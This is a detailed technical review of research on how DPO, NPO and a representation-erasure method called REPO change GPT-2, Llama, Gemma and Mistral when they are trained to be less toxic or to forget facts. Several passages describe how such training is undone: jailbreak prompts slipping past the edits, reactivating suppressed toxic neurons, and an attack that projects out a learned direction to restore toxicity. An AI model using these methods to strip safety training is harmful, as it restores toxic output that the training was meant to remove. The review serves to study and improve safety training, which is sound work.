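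In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) found this kind of selectivity. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which certain combinations of a task and an object count as unsafe. DPO, an unlearning loss and ordinary safety fine-tuning all made small changes to the MLP weights. These changes acted mainly on unsafe inputs, moving them towards the weights' null space, the set of inputs that a matrix turns into zero. Jailbreak prompts, which disguise an unsafe request, produced activations closer to those of safe inputs, so the edit had little effect on them. The same happens in the arithmetic above. If a disguised input has the same length as x but a cosine of only 0.1 with it, the edit lowers its dot product by 0.13 instead of 1.34.

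Jain and colleagues ran similar analyses on Llama 2 and Llama 3, comparing the pretrained models with their chat versions. This comparison is weaker evidence about safety training, since chat models also learn to follow instructions in general.

### GPT-2 medium after DPO

The best-known case is the DPO experiment by Lee, Bai and colleagues. Training converged after about 6,000 of their 24,576 preference pairs. On the 1,199 test prompts, the average score from Perspective API, an automated toxicity detector, fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 21.7 to 23.3. Subtracting the value vector of one highly toxic neuron from the original model's last layer raised perplexity by about as much, but reduced the toxicity score only to 0.305.

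For example, the original model's most likely next token after the prompt "Holy" was a swear word, while the new model continued with "cow". The swear word was still among the new model's five most likely next tokens.

The toxic neurons' average activations dropped even though cosine similarities stayed above 0.99 throughout the model, including in the token embeddings and attention heads. Lee, Bai and colleagues attribute the drop to the residual stream because the toxic neurons' own vectors did not change.

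The cosines alone don't establish this. If the old and new vectors are equally long, a cosine of 0.99 allows an edit 14 per cent of that length, which could change the dot product in the example above by as much as 4.2. Lee, Bai and colleagues also report an average "norm difference" below 0.00001. If that is the length of the edit, the neuron's own edit could change the dot product in the example by at most 0.0003, and nearly all of the drop must come from the stream. If it is the difference between the lengths of the old and new vectors, it doesn't limit how far a key could have rotated. Applying the old keys to the new model's stream, and the new keys to the old model's stream, would test this directly.

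Sepahvand and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 2,000 neurons most aligned with toxicity. After DPO, NPO and REPO, these neurons' key and value vectors still had a cosine similarity very close to 1 with the originals, but their activations had changed, most of all under REPO. They attribute the activation changes to the small adjustments in the keys and values. However, all three methods also changed other weights, so changed inputs from earlier layers could also explain the result.

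### The learned offset

Lee, Bai and colleagues describe the shift in the stream as a learned *offset*. At a given layer, it is the difference between the two models' streams just before the MLP:

δ = x_DPO − x_original

Each key vector k has an activation region, the set of inputs x for which its neuron's activation is positive. With GELU, this is the half of the space where k·x > 0. On this account, the offset moves the residual stream out of the toxic neurons' activation regions, so these neurons stay off even though their keys and values are intact.

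To illustrate this, they plotted streams from both models at layer 19, which contains one of the most toxic neurons. After DPO, the streams had shifted in a consistent direction across prompts, and the neuron was active less often. They found similar shifts at layers 12, 13 and 18. One axis of these plots is the average offset, so the average stream is bound to move along it. The plots are still informative because individual prompts moved in much the same way.

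*MetaSteer* (2026), which presents a method for steering models through their attention weights, uses a similar approximation:

h_DPO(x) ≈ h_original(x) + α d

Here h is the hidden state, d is a roughly fixed direction and α is a constant. The paper notes that the mathematics of DPO alone does not guarantee a common direction, because different examples compare different pairs of tokens.

An attack by Sepahvand and colleagues partly tests the offset explanation. For each block, they calculated the average difference between the original and unlearned models' hidden states on toxic examples. They then removed the component along that direction from the unlearned model's hidden states as it generated text. In their DPO version of GPT-2 medium, toxicity rose from 0.224 to 0.315, compared with 0.513 before DPO, so a little under a third of the reduction disappeared. In Gemma 2B, it barely rose,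 from 0.244 to 0.248. A single average direction therefore seems to account for some of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and very little in Gemma. The test is imperfect because removing the component sets it to zero instead of restoring its original value.

### Why value vectors moved the opposite way

Lee, Bai and colleagues looked for the source of the offset by comparing it with the changes in the value vectors of earlier layers. Most of the value vectors in the layers just before layer 19 had moved in the opposite direction to the offset, although the researchers had expected them to move in the same direction.

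Most of these neurons are inactive on the test prompts, so their GELU activations are slightly negative. Multiplying a backward shift by a negative activation gives a forward contribution. For example, if a value vector moves by −0.0004 along the offset's direction and the neuron's activation is −0.05, the neuron adds +0.00002 to the offset.

That is tiny, but more than 70,000 neurons come before layer 19. If 70,000 of them each added 0.00002 in the same direction, the total would be 1.4, slightly more than the shift that switched off the neuron in the earlier example. This ignores the rescaling before each MLP. If their contributions had random signs, the total would typically be only about 0.005. Moving a value vector of length 1 sideways by 0.0004 leaves its cosine similarity with the original at about 0.9999999.

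The opposite movement also follows from the chain rule. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the MLP's output, so that training tries to move the output along −g. For one token, a neuron's value vector changes by

Δv = −η m g

where η is the learning rate and m is the neuron's activation. The neuron's contribution to the output therefore changes by

m Δv = −η m² g

Since m² is never negative, the contribution always moves in the intended direction, even when m is negative and the value vector moves the opposite way.

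Yang and colleagues report that about half the neurons in Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral have negative average activations, a much smaller share than in GPT-2 medium. If every value vector in one of these models shifted the same way, the contributions of the positive and negative neurons would largely cancel. The formula avoids this by moving the two kinds of neuron in opposite directions. We should therefore expect the mostly backward movement that Lee, Bai and colleagues saw to be specific to GPT-2, even if offsets in other models also come from many small contributions.

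Hong and colleagues' restoration experiments on larger models, with seven billion parameters, raise doubt about the value vectors' role. Putting back the original value vectors recovered almost no knowledge. If value vectors produced most of the offset, restoring even a few layers of them should have recovered at least a little. The offset in those models may come from key vectors or attention weights instead, or it may work differently for facts than for toxicity.

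### Bypassed or removed?

Lee, Bai and colleagues conclude that DPO bypassed GPT-2's ability to produce toxic text rather than removing it. The toxic neurons' value vectors still promote the same words, and toxicity returned when the researchers made those neurons fire again.

Reactivating the neurons gives stronger evidence than comparing the weights, because it shows that the neurons can still produce toxic text in the model after DPO. Similar weights don't prove that a capability is still usable. As the worked example shows, an edit that leaves a cosine of 0.999 can stop a neuron from activating on the inputs that matter. Reactivation doesn't show that DPO worked only by avoiding these neurons, though, and Yang and colleagues later found that toxic neurons account for only part of its effect.

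### Why the change is spread so thinly

Lee, Bai and colleagues conjecture that the change is small and widely spread because training penalises the model for moving away from the reference model. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. DPO's basic loss has no separate KL term, but its comparison with the reference model serves a similar purpose. Lee, Bai and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study of ordinary fine-tuning without such a penalty, in which models learned new tasks through localised changes in late layers.

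Yang and colleagues also think KL regularisation is probably why value vectors in their four models kept cosines of 0.99. They added an explicit KL penalty to DPO, but chose its strength to preserve the quality of the model's text, so their experiments don't isolate its effect on the weights.

The KL divergence penalty constrains the weights only indirectly, because it depends on the model's outputs. It can be large for a small edit aligned with common inputs and zero for a large edit in a direction that no input uses.

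In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with and without a KL penalty. Training left 69.8 per cent of the weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8 per cent without it. A model trained with SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model, kept 86.5 per cent of its weights unchanged.

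The training data made a much bigger difference. DPO left 81.4 per cent of the weights unchanged in a Llama model that had already been fine-tuned on similar data, but only about 7 per cent in models that had not. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore argue that updates are sparse mainly when the training text resembles what the model would already write. The GPT-2 experiment fits this description because GPT-2 itself generated the training pairs.

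However, a count of unchanged weights can miss a change that is spread thinly across many weights. Mukherjee and colleagues treat a weight as unchanged if it moves by no more than 0.00001. In the offset example, a value vector that moves by 0.0004 changes each of its 1,024 entries by only about 0.00001, so their measure could miss much of the offset.

Numerical precision also affects how many weights appear to change. Many models store weights in bfloat16, a format with few significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) estimates that rounding hides any update smaller than about 1/256 of the weight, and identifies the learning rate as the main factor in how many weights visibly change. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) also says that rounding makes updates look sparser, but argues that the underlying pattern comes from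 the structure of the pretrained weights, which steers KL-constrained training towards some weights and away from others.

The learning rate could also explain much of the result in GPT-2. Lee, Bai and colleagues used a rate of 0.000001 and batches of four pairs, so training on 6,000 pairs took about 1,500 updates. Their optimiser, RMSprop, divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, which makes a typical step about as large as the learning rate. Even a weight that moved in the same direction at every step would therefore change by only about 0.0015. RMSprop may also help spread the change across weights, because it takes similar-sized steps for weights with small gradients, such as those in the value vectors of nearly inactive neurons, and for other weights. Repeating the experiment at several learning rates, with and without the reference model in the loss, would separate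 these explanations.

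## Which parts of the model carry the effect of preference training?

Lee, Bai and colleagues showed that toxic neurons in GPT-2 medium become less active after DPO. But thousands of other neurons change at the same time, so the reduced activity of those few toxic neurons may not be why the model writes less toxic text. Yang and colleagues tested this by replacing activations in the original model with their average values after DPO, one group of neurons at a time.

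### The most aligned neurons

GPT-2 medium, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B were trained with DPO on the 24,576 pairs from the earlier GPT-2 experiment. Each model then continued the same 1,199 test prompts, and the classifier Detoxify scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 1.

| | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of the original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
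| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Original model with the 256 most aligned neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Share of DPO's reduction | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |

In GPT-2 medium, for example, patching lowered toxicity by 0.080, while DPO lowered it by 0.335. (For Mistral, an appendix gives the score after DPO as 0.221, which would raise the share to about 18 per cent.)

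The toxic-neuron explanation works best in GPT-2 medium, the model for which Lee, Bai and colleagues proposed it. Patching only the 59 neurons whose value vectors promote toxic words reproduced 19.7 per cent of DPO's reduction, although they make up just 0.06 per cent of the model's neurons. In the three larger models, the same test patched between 3 and 14 neurons and reproduced less than 2 per cent.

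### Four groups of neurons

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues measured how every neuron's contribution along the toxicity direction changed. The contribution fell in 58 per cent of GPT-2 medium's neurons and in 52 to 53 per cent of the neurons in the larger models, and rose in all the others.

They then took the neurons whose contribution fell and sorted them into four groups, by whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO. A negative activation reverses a value vector's effect, so a neuron whose value vector points away from toxicity can still add toxicity to the stream. The percentages below are shares of the neurons whose contribution fell.

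| Value vector | Activation before DPO | Effect before DPO | Change after DPO | GPT-2 | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Positive | Adds toxicity | Activation falls, so it adds less | 6.9% | 25.4% | 28.8% | 29.7% |
| Anti-aligned | Negative | Adds toxicity | Activation rises, so it adds less | 50.9% | 25.5% | 28.6% | 29.8% |
| Aligned | Negative | Subtracts toxicity | Activation falls, so it subtracts more | 39.1% | 24.4% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
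| Anti-aligned | Positive | Subtracts toxicity | Activation rises, so it subtracts more | 3.2% | 24.6% | 21.3% | 20.2% |

A negative activation reverses a neuron's value vector, and some anti-aligned value vectors promote swear words when reversed. A neuron with such a vector and an activation of −0.05 makes swearing slightly more likely, and this effect shrinks if DPO moves the activation to −0.03. In GPT-2 medium, about half of the neurons that helped to reduce toxicity were anti-aligned neurons with negative activations, largely because most of that model's activations are negative. According to Yang and colleagues, the earlier toxic-neuron account considered only the aligned neurons with positive activations.

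The way Yang and colleagues group neurons can make DPO look more selective than it is, as if it had adjusted each neuron according to its orientation. They include a neuron in a group only if its contribution to toxicity fell. Since value vectors barely move, an aligned neuron can qualify only if its activation fell, and an anti-aligned one only if its activation rose. Their finding that activations fell in the aligned groups and rose in the anti-aligned ones therefore follows from how they defined the groups.

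### Why about half of the neurons move the other way

Across all neurons, the change in activation had almost no correlation with alignment, and Yang and colleagues call the shifts "largely random". The learned offset described earlier could produce this pattern. A neuron's key vector determines how the offset changes its activation, and its value vector determines whether that change raises or lowers toxicity. If the two vectors are mostly unrelated, the changes will raise toxicity in about half of the neurons and lower it in the other half.

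A small imbalance can have a large effect. Mistral has 458,752 MLP neurons, so a split of 52 to 48 per cent leaves a surplus of about 18,000 that lower toxicity. If every neuron's contribution changed by the same amount, the 256 most aligned neurons would each need to change by about 71 times that amount to match the surplus. Real contributions vary in size, so this only illustrates that small changes across many neurons can add up to more than large changes in a few.

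Yang and colleagues describe DPO as balancing opposing effects. I think the increases are more likely to be side effects. The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of whole answers, so training need not correct a neuron that moves the wrong way if other neurons outweigh it.

Some of the change in activations may also be a statistical artefact. In GPT-2 medium and Mistral, neurons with higher activations before DPO tended to have larger drops, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.35. Yang and colleagues attribute this to regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be closer to average the next time.

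### Patching all four groups

Patching all four groups together reproduced most of DPO's reduction in Llama and Gemma, and exceeded it in GPT-2 medium and Mistral. The patching also lowered the F1 score, which measures how closely a model's continuations of 2,000 Wikipedia sentences match the words of the real text.

| | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
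| Toxicity with all four groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| Share of DPO's reduction | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |
| F1 of the original model | 0.193 | 0.225 | 0.231 | 0.221 |
| F1 after DPO | 0.195 | 0.221 | 0.228 | 0.223 |
| F1 with all four groups patched | 0.170 | 0.207 | 0.213 | 0.209 |

Patching hardly changed perplexity, whereas DPO roughly doubled it in Llama. Patching therefore reproduces DPO's reduction in toxicity, but not all of its other effects on the model.

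Yang and colleagues think patching can beat DPO because it leaves out the neurons that moved in the opposite direction. When they patched those neurons instead, toxicity rose above its original level in all four models, reaching 0.853 in GPT-2 medium. The second patch is a useful control because both patches hold roughly half of the neurons at constant values. If that alone reduced toxicity, both patches should have reduced it. But in GPT-2 medium, the control also raised perplexity from about 22 to more than 400, so part of its high toxicity score may come from incoherent text.

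However, even a random change to the activations would lower some neurons' contributions to toxicity, and patching only those neurons would probably make the model less toxic. The experiment therefore shows that widespread changes in MLP activations can reproduce DPO's effect, but not that DPO works through these four groups. A better test would be to patch every MLP neuron, including those whose contributions to toxicity rose. If toxicity then fell less than it does under DPO, attention would be a likely source of the difference.

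Yang and colleagues always added the groups in the same order, so their results show the separate effect of only the first group, the aligned neurons with positive activations. In Llama, patching this group of about 61,000 neurons lowered toxicity only to 0.488, the same as patching the 256 most aligned neurons. In GPT-2 medium, patching about 4,000 such neurons reproduced 41 per cent of DPO's reduction in toxicity.

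### An edit that needs no training

If many small shifts in activation are enough, it should be possible to make them directly. Yang and colleagues did this with a rule that uses only the toxicity probe and the original model's activations:

- for neurons that add toxicity, the new activation is (1 − α)m
- for neurons that subtract toxicity, the new activation is (1 + α)m

Here m is the original activation and α is a small constant. The rule doesn't depend on which way DPO moved a neuron. In the main version α was 0.01, so activations changed by 1 per cent. The edit covered the 55 per cent of neurons in each group that ranked highest by alignment. Toxicity fell to 0.203 in GPT-2 medium, 0.241 in Llama, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.125 in Mistral. It matched DPO's level in Llama and was lower than DPO's in the other three models, but F1 was 0.012 to 0.025 lower than after DPO.

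Editing 80 per cent of the neurons further reduced both toxicity, to 0.045 in Llama, and F1. Another version replaced the probe with the difference between the average embeddings of five swear words and of five friendly words such as "hello" and "thanks". With 60 per cent of neurons edited, this version beat DPO in Gemma and Mistral and came close in the other two models.

Toxicity was higher in all four models with α at 0.05 and half of the neurons edited than with α at 0.01 and 55 per cent edited, although each push was five times as strong. In Mistral, it was 0.264 instead of 0.125. This is hard to explain if the edit works only by pushing activations away from toxicity. The paper defines m as an average over prompts and tokens, so the edit may also replace varying activations with constants, which could account for part of its effect. Running the edit with α set to zero would show how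 large that part is.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they represent toxicity by a single direction, although it may need several, and that they assume a neuron's contribution is proportional to its projection onto that direction. They tested only toxicity, but expect similar groups of neurons to appear when DPO targets other two-sided properties, such as biased and unbiased text.

### Neurons that change the most

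Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed during DPO, rather than by their alignment with a target direction. They first trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B to follow instructions, then used DPO to make them respond more safely to harmful requests. Their patching method runs the DPO model alongside the model being patched and copies the chosen neurons' activations across for each new token, instead of replacing them with constants.

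Copying about 20,000 neurons, or 3 to 6 per cent of the total, into the instruction-trained models brought their safety scores close to those of the DPO models. Chen and colleagues say that this recovers more than 90 per cent of DPO's safety performance. By their scores, copying recovered 102 per cent of the improvement that DPO produced in Llama, 97 per cent in Mistral and 81 per cent in Gemma. Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer had no clear effect. But the random neurons weren't matched for how much their activations changed, and neurons that changed a lot will naturally transfer more of DPO's effect than neurons that barely changed.

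The vocabulary tokens closest to the top neurons' value vectors had no visible connection with safety, so a search for neurons that promote harmful words would probably have missed these neurons. The effect was comparatively concentrated, but it still involved almost 80 times as many neurons as the 256 that Yang and colleagues patched.

Chen and colleagues trained only scaling factors for MLP activations and left the attention weights unchanged, so their experiment can't show how much attention would contribute in ordinary DPO.

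### MLP activations or attention?

Hong and colleagues compared the two in versions of Llama 2 7B chat and OLMo 7B that had unlearned facts. They chose ten well-known concepts for each model, such as Harry Potter for Llama and diabetes for OLMo. For each concept, they took 6,000 paragraphs from OLMo's training data or from a public replica of Llama's. They then used DPO or gradient difference to train the models to forget the concepts. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's outputs on other text.

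Next they restored parts of the original model and calculated the knowledge recovery score over 30 tokens. A score of 1 means full recovery. In a stricter version, they restored one component while holding the others at their unlearned values, including in later layers.

| Restored component | Recovery score | Score with the other components held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP value vectors | below 0.001 | very small |
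| Attention outputs, middle or late layers | above 0.3 to 0.4 | about 0.08 in Llama, 0.2 in OLMo |
| MLP activations, last few layers | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| MLP activations and attention outputs together | above 0.9 at the peak | |

Attention looks important in the basic experiment because restoring it changes the input to later MLPs, which then produce activations closer to the original ones. When Hong and colleagues prevented this, most of the recovery disappeared, so attention seems to matter mainly through its effect on MLP activations in the last layers.

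The score is based on squared differences from the original model's token scores, not on the share of questions the model answers correctly. Because the differences are squared, a score of 0.8 means that the typical difference is still about 45 per cent of what it was. The score also counts differences that don't affect the output, such as the same number added to every token's score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

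The results also don't show which weights caused the effect, since restoring late activations can bring back information that an early edit had blocked.

### Where the weights change and where the effect appears

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared hidden states before and after unlearning and found that they stayed very similar through the first two thirds of the layers, then diverged sharply. This fits Hong and colleagues' finding that late activations have a strong effect. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025), however, used gradients to estimate how updates to each layer affect a model's performance, and found weaker effects in deeper layers for NPO. Both patterns can occur in the same model, because a small early change can grow as it passes through later layers.

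The same reasoning explains how sparse weight changes could accompany widespread activation shifts. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, propose two reasons why DPO changes relatively few weights. First, the preferred and rejected answers often push a weight in opposite directions, so much of the gradient cancels. Second, a small share of the training pairs determines most of the update. Their theory relies on a linear approximation of training, but they found both kinds of sparsity in GPT-2 and in models with seven to nine billion parameters.

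Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, argues that the effect of preference training is concentrated in the model's middle layers. He patched whole layers between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, using 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and found the strongest effects around the middle. In a regression, layer 8 of 16 was the only layer where the distance between the two models' activations predicted the effect of patching.

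This is weak evidence about DPO. Chaudhury describes the tuned model as the product of supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate preference training. The regression coefficient for layer 8 was also negative, meaning a larger change in activations went with a smaller gain. The hidden state at layer 8 includes everything earlier layers added, so a strong effect there doesn't mean the tuning acted on that layer.

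### What measurements of the top neurons can miss

Measuring the most aligned neurons shows whether they changed, but not how much of the suppression they cause. If the 256 most aligned neurons in Llama account for about 3 per cent of DPO's effect, two methods could change them equally and still produce text that differs greatly in toxicity. A method could also change them a lot with little effect on the output.

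Hong and colleagues restored entire layers of activations, so their results don't show which neurons in those layers matter. But together with Yang and colleagues' patching results, they suggest measuring the signed contribution of every MLP neuron, layer by layer, and treating the most aligned neurons as a small part of the total. There may be no single direction that represents facts about a person or a book, so for those targets, restoring whole layers may be more informative than ranking neurons.

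A longer list of neurons can still miss most of a method's effect. Sepahvand and colleagues measured 2,000 aligned neurons instead of 256, but in Llama even the group of 61,000 aligned neurons with positive activations reproduced only about 3 per cent of DPO's effect. They also found that DPO and NPO produced smaller changes than REPO, spread over more tokens and layers, so a short list is especially likely to miss part of their effect.

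Patching into the original model tests only whether a group of neurons is enough to reproduce an effect. The top 256 neurons could be insufficient alone and still be necessary in combination with others. One could test whether they are necessary by restoring only those neurons to their original activations in the DPO model and measuring how much toxicity returns.

### Evidence on NPO

There is much less causal evidence on NPO than on DPO. For NPO, Hong and colleagues tested only the model's answers. As training changed the answers about the target concepts, answers to unrelated questions also drifted from the original model's. The test does not show which components produce this side effect.

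The closest equivalent to the DPO experiments comes from Lee, Kim and Jo, who included 18 NPO models among the 150 unlearned models that they tested with their erasure score, where 1 means erasure to the level of a retrained model. They chose one version of each method for its balance of forgetting, privacy and usefulness:

| Method | Erasure score |
|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.515 |
| NPO | 0.619 |
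| DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer | 0.686 |
| SimNPO | 0.739 |

All four scores are below 0.77, the threshold that best separated models trained on the forget set from models that had never seen it. The differences between them may reflect training settings as much as unlearning methods. When Lee, Kim and Jo included the erasure score in their selection criteria, they chose an NPO model with a learning rate of 0.00005 instead of 0.00002, and its score was 0.199 higher, or about 0.82. The measurement also can't separate attention from the MLP, because it patches the whole residual stream.

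Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, give more detailed but less direct evidence. They trained Llama 3.2 3B to forget facts about celebrities with five methods, including DPO and NPO. To estimate each neuron's influence on the correct answer, they multiplied its activation by the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to that activation. The product is positive if the neuron makes the answer more likely and negative if it makes the answer less likely.

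Yang, Kim and colleagues then found that negative influence generally grew more than positive influence fell. Unlearning therefore seems to suppress an answer largely by increasing some neurons' negative influence on it, while many neurons that support it keep their influence. This resembles the mix of reduced toxic contributions and increased opposing ones in DPO models, but the finding also covers NPO. The neuron totals include individual values in the attention queries, keys, values and outputs as well as those in the MLP, so they don't show how much of the suppression comes from each of these parts.

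Gradient estimates are reliable only for small changes in activation, and the estimates in this analysis were not checked by copying activations between models. Patching NPO's activations into the original model would show whether the DPO findings also apply to NPO. The patching could start with the most aligned neurons, then move to whole MLP layers and attention outputs.

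## Does representation erasure change the target neurons more than DPO and NPO do?

REPO acts directly on hidden states, whereas the DPO and NPO losses depend only on output probabilities. Sepahvand and colleagues, who introduced REPO in February 2026, train the model until a small second network can no longer predict from a token's hidden state whether the text is toxic. In their measurements, REPO changed the activations of toxic neurons more than DPO or NPO did, and it reduced toxicity further. But REPO also changed the weights more overall, which alone may explain the larger change in those neurons.

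These results come from a single paper, and there seems to be no independent replication yet. The website of the machine learning conference ICML lists the work as *REPO*, with a shorter abstract that repeats the claim of "deep, localized edits to toxicity-encoding neurons". Several authors work at the Montreal institute Mila, but Mila (2026) doesn't list REPO among its main-conference and workshop papers, so it is unclear which part of the conference the ICML listing belongs to.

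### How REPO works

Concept erasure means removing one kind of information from a model's hidden states while keeping the rest. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, give the example of removing a person's gender while keeping their profession. This is difficult because hidden states encode many correlated concepts. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, point out that removing one concept therefore risks damaging the others. REPO addresses this risk by combining an erasure term with a term that preserves the model's behaviour on harmless text.

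The training data are the 24,576 pairs from the earlier DPO experiment on GPT-2. Joining each prompt to its harmless continuation gives a benign sequence, with the label d = 0, and joining it to its toxic continuation gives a toxic sequence, with the label d = 1. A training step then goes as follows:

1. The language model reads both sequences and produces a hidden state hₜ for every token at the final transformer block.
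2. A small network called the discriminator reads each hₜ separately and outputs qₜ, its estimate of the probability that the token comes from a toxic sequence.
3. The discriminator's weights move in the direction that improves these estimates.
4. The language model's weights move in the direction that makes the estimates worse, while keeping its predictions on the benign sequence close to those of the reference model.

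The discriminator has a single hidden layer of 16 units, so it adds almost nothing to the cost of training. Its loss is the usual one for a yes-or-no classifier, averaged over tokens and sequences:

L_dom = E[ −d log qₜ − (1 − d) log(1 − qₜ) ]

The term that protects benign behaviour is a KL divergence, averaged over the tokens of the benign sequences:

L_retain = E[ KL( π_ref(· | s≤ₜ) ‖ π_θ(· | s≤ₜ) ) ]

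Here s≤ₜ is the text up to token t, and each π is a model's full probability distribution over the next token. The discriminator minimises L_dom, while the language model minimises

α L_retain − (1 − α) L_dom

where α is a number between 0 and 1. The minus sign sets the two networks against each other. To train both in one backward pass, REPO places a *gradient reversal layer* between them, which passes hidden states forward unchanged and multiplies gradients by −1 on the way back.

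If the discriminator gives a toxic token q = 0.8, the derivative of its loss with respect to the token's pre-sigmoid score is q − d = −0.2. The discriminator adjusts its weights to raise the score, while the reversed gradient changes the language model so that the token's hidden state gets a lower one. At q = 0.99 the derivative is only −0.01, so the reversed gradient is weakest for the toxic tokens that the discriminator identifies most confidently. If the discriminator cannot distinguish toxic from benign tokens at all, q is 0.5 everywhere and L_dom is log 2, or about 0.69. With an ideal discriminator and equal numbers of benign and toxic tokens, L_dom equals log 2 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of hidden states, a measure of how far they differ. Changing the language model to raise L_dom then makes the two sets overlap more.

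This affects the output because the model computes its next-token scores as a linear function of the final hidden state. If the state after a toxic word were identical to one from harmless text, the model would predict the same next word. The reversed gradient also pushes benign states towards toxic ones, but the KL term counteracts this, so the toxic states should do most of the moving.

The discriminator receives one hidden state at a time, without information about which pair it came from. REPO therefore only requires a toxic token's state to resemble benign states in general, not those of its own harmless counterpart. DPO's loss, by contrast, directly compares the two answers to the same prompt. The pairs still help REPO by matching the topics of the toxic and benign sets.

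REPO's loss also doesn't directly penalise the first word of a toxic continuation. The model predicts that word from its state at the last prompt token, which is the same in both sequences because later tokens can't affect it. The discriminator therefore can't tell the sequences apart at that token, and the KL term keeps the prediction close to the reference model's. The erasure term starts to matter one token later, when the model has processed a word that differs between the two continuations. REPO may still make a toxic start less likely by generalising from other text, especially if the prompt is already offensive.

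It is unclear which term α weights. α was 0.2 for both GPT-2 models and 0.5 for Gemma 2B. In the formula, a value of 0.2 gives the erasure term four times the weight of the KL term, but the paper's appendix describes α as the weight on the erasure term, which would give the KL term more weight.

### Toxicity and fluency

The table gives average toxicity scores from Perspective API. "Paired data" means prompts from the same dataset as the training pairs, and "elicitation prompts" means the 1,199 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The GPT-2 small scores after unlearning come from the paper's main text. The other two models' scores come from its table of attacks, which also lists toxicity before each attack.

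| | Original | REPO | DPO | NPO | RMU | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, paired data (forget set) | 0.282 | 0.096 | 0.151 | 0.139 | 0.153 | |
| GPT-2 medium, paired data | 0.281 | 0.116 | 0.144 | 0.143 | 0.215 | 0.120 |
| GPT-2 medium, elicitation prompts | 0.513 | 0.206 | 0.224 | 0.230 | 0.363 | 0.332 |
| Gemma 2B, paired data | 0.208 | 0.083 | 0.146 | 0.247 | 0.206 | 0.160 |
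| Gemma 2B, elicitation prompts | 0.486 | 0.215 | 0.244 | 0.439 | 0.356 | 0.412 |

REPO has the lowest toxicity in every row, but its lead over DPO depends on the prompts. On the paired data, REPO reduces Gemma's toxicity twice as much as DPO does. On the elicitation prompts, which are a better test of whether the effect generalises, REPO's reduction is only 6 per cent larger than DPO's in GPT-2 medium and 12 per cent larger in Gemma. The table has no error bars, so it is hard to say how much of these smaller gaps is noise.

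NPO had almost no effect in Gemma, and toxicity on the paired data rose from 0.208 to 0.247. Since NPO worked well in both GPT-2 models, the most likely explanation is poor training settings. Its learning rate in Gemma was a tenth of REPO's.

REPO seems to have reduced fluency only slightly. GPT-2 small's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 28.0 to 28.2, and its F1 score stayed at 0.193. Perplexity on toxic continuations rose from 18.1 to 70.8, so the average toxic token became about a quarter as likely, even though no term in the loss directly lowers the probability of toxic text.

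Sepahvand and colleagues also tested Gemma 2B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. The original model answered 41.8 per cent correctly. The score was 42.2 per cent after either REPO or DPO, 42.3 after NPO, 41.8 after circuit breakers and 41.1 after RMU. None of the methods did much damage by this measure, but NPO's score is little evidence that it can remove toxicity without such damage, because it had barely reduced Gemma's toxicity.

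Some of the paper's figures for GPT-2 small disagree. The tables of ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a method, give REPO's toxicity as 0.102 on the forget set, not 0.096, and as 0.191 on the elicitation prompts, where the main text has 0.21. The main text also reports a perplexity of 23.6 on Wikipedia text, while the 28.2 above comes from an ablation table that includes the original model's score. None of these differences changes the ranking of the methods.

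### Which parts of the design matter

The ablations compare REPO with simpler forms of training on GPT-2 small:

| Training | Toxicity, forget set | Toxicity, elicitation prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.282 | 0.512 | 28.0 |
| Ordinary training on the benign text only | 0.237 | 0.445 | 45.8 |
| SURE-style loss | 0.202 | 0.375 | 34.0 |
| REPO with a linear discriminator | 0.136 | 0.240 | 28.3 |
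| REPO with a two-layer discriminator | 0.102 | 0.191 | 28.2 |

SURE, an earlier erasure method by four of the same authors, was designed for image classifiers. Like REPO, it trains a model against a discriminator, but here it reduced toxicity much less than REPO and damaged fluency more.

Sepahvand and colleagues included ordinary training on benign text to check that REPO's gains don't come only from its retain term, but that baseline uses a different loss. REPO's retain term alone would change nothing, because the model starts as an exact copy of the reference and the KL divergence is already zero. The baseline does show how much damage the wrong way of protecting benign behaviour can do. Ordinary training pulls the model towards the particular words in the benign continuations, whereas the KL term penalises departures from the reference model's whole distribution.

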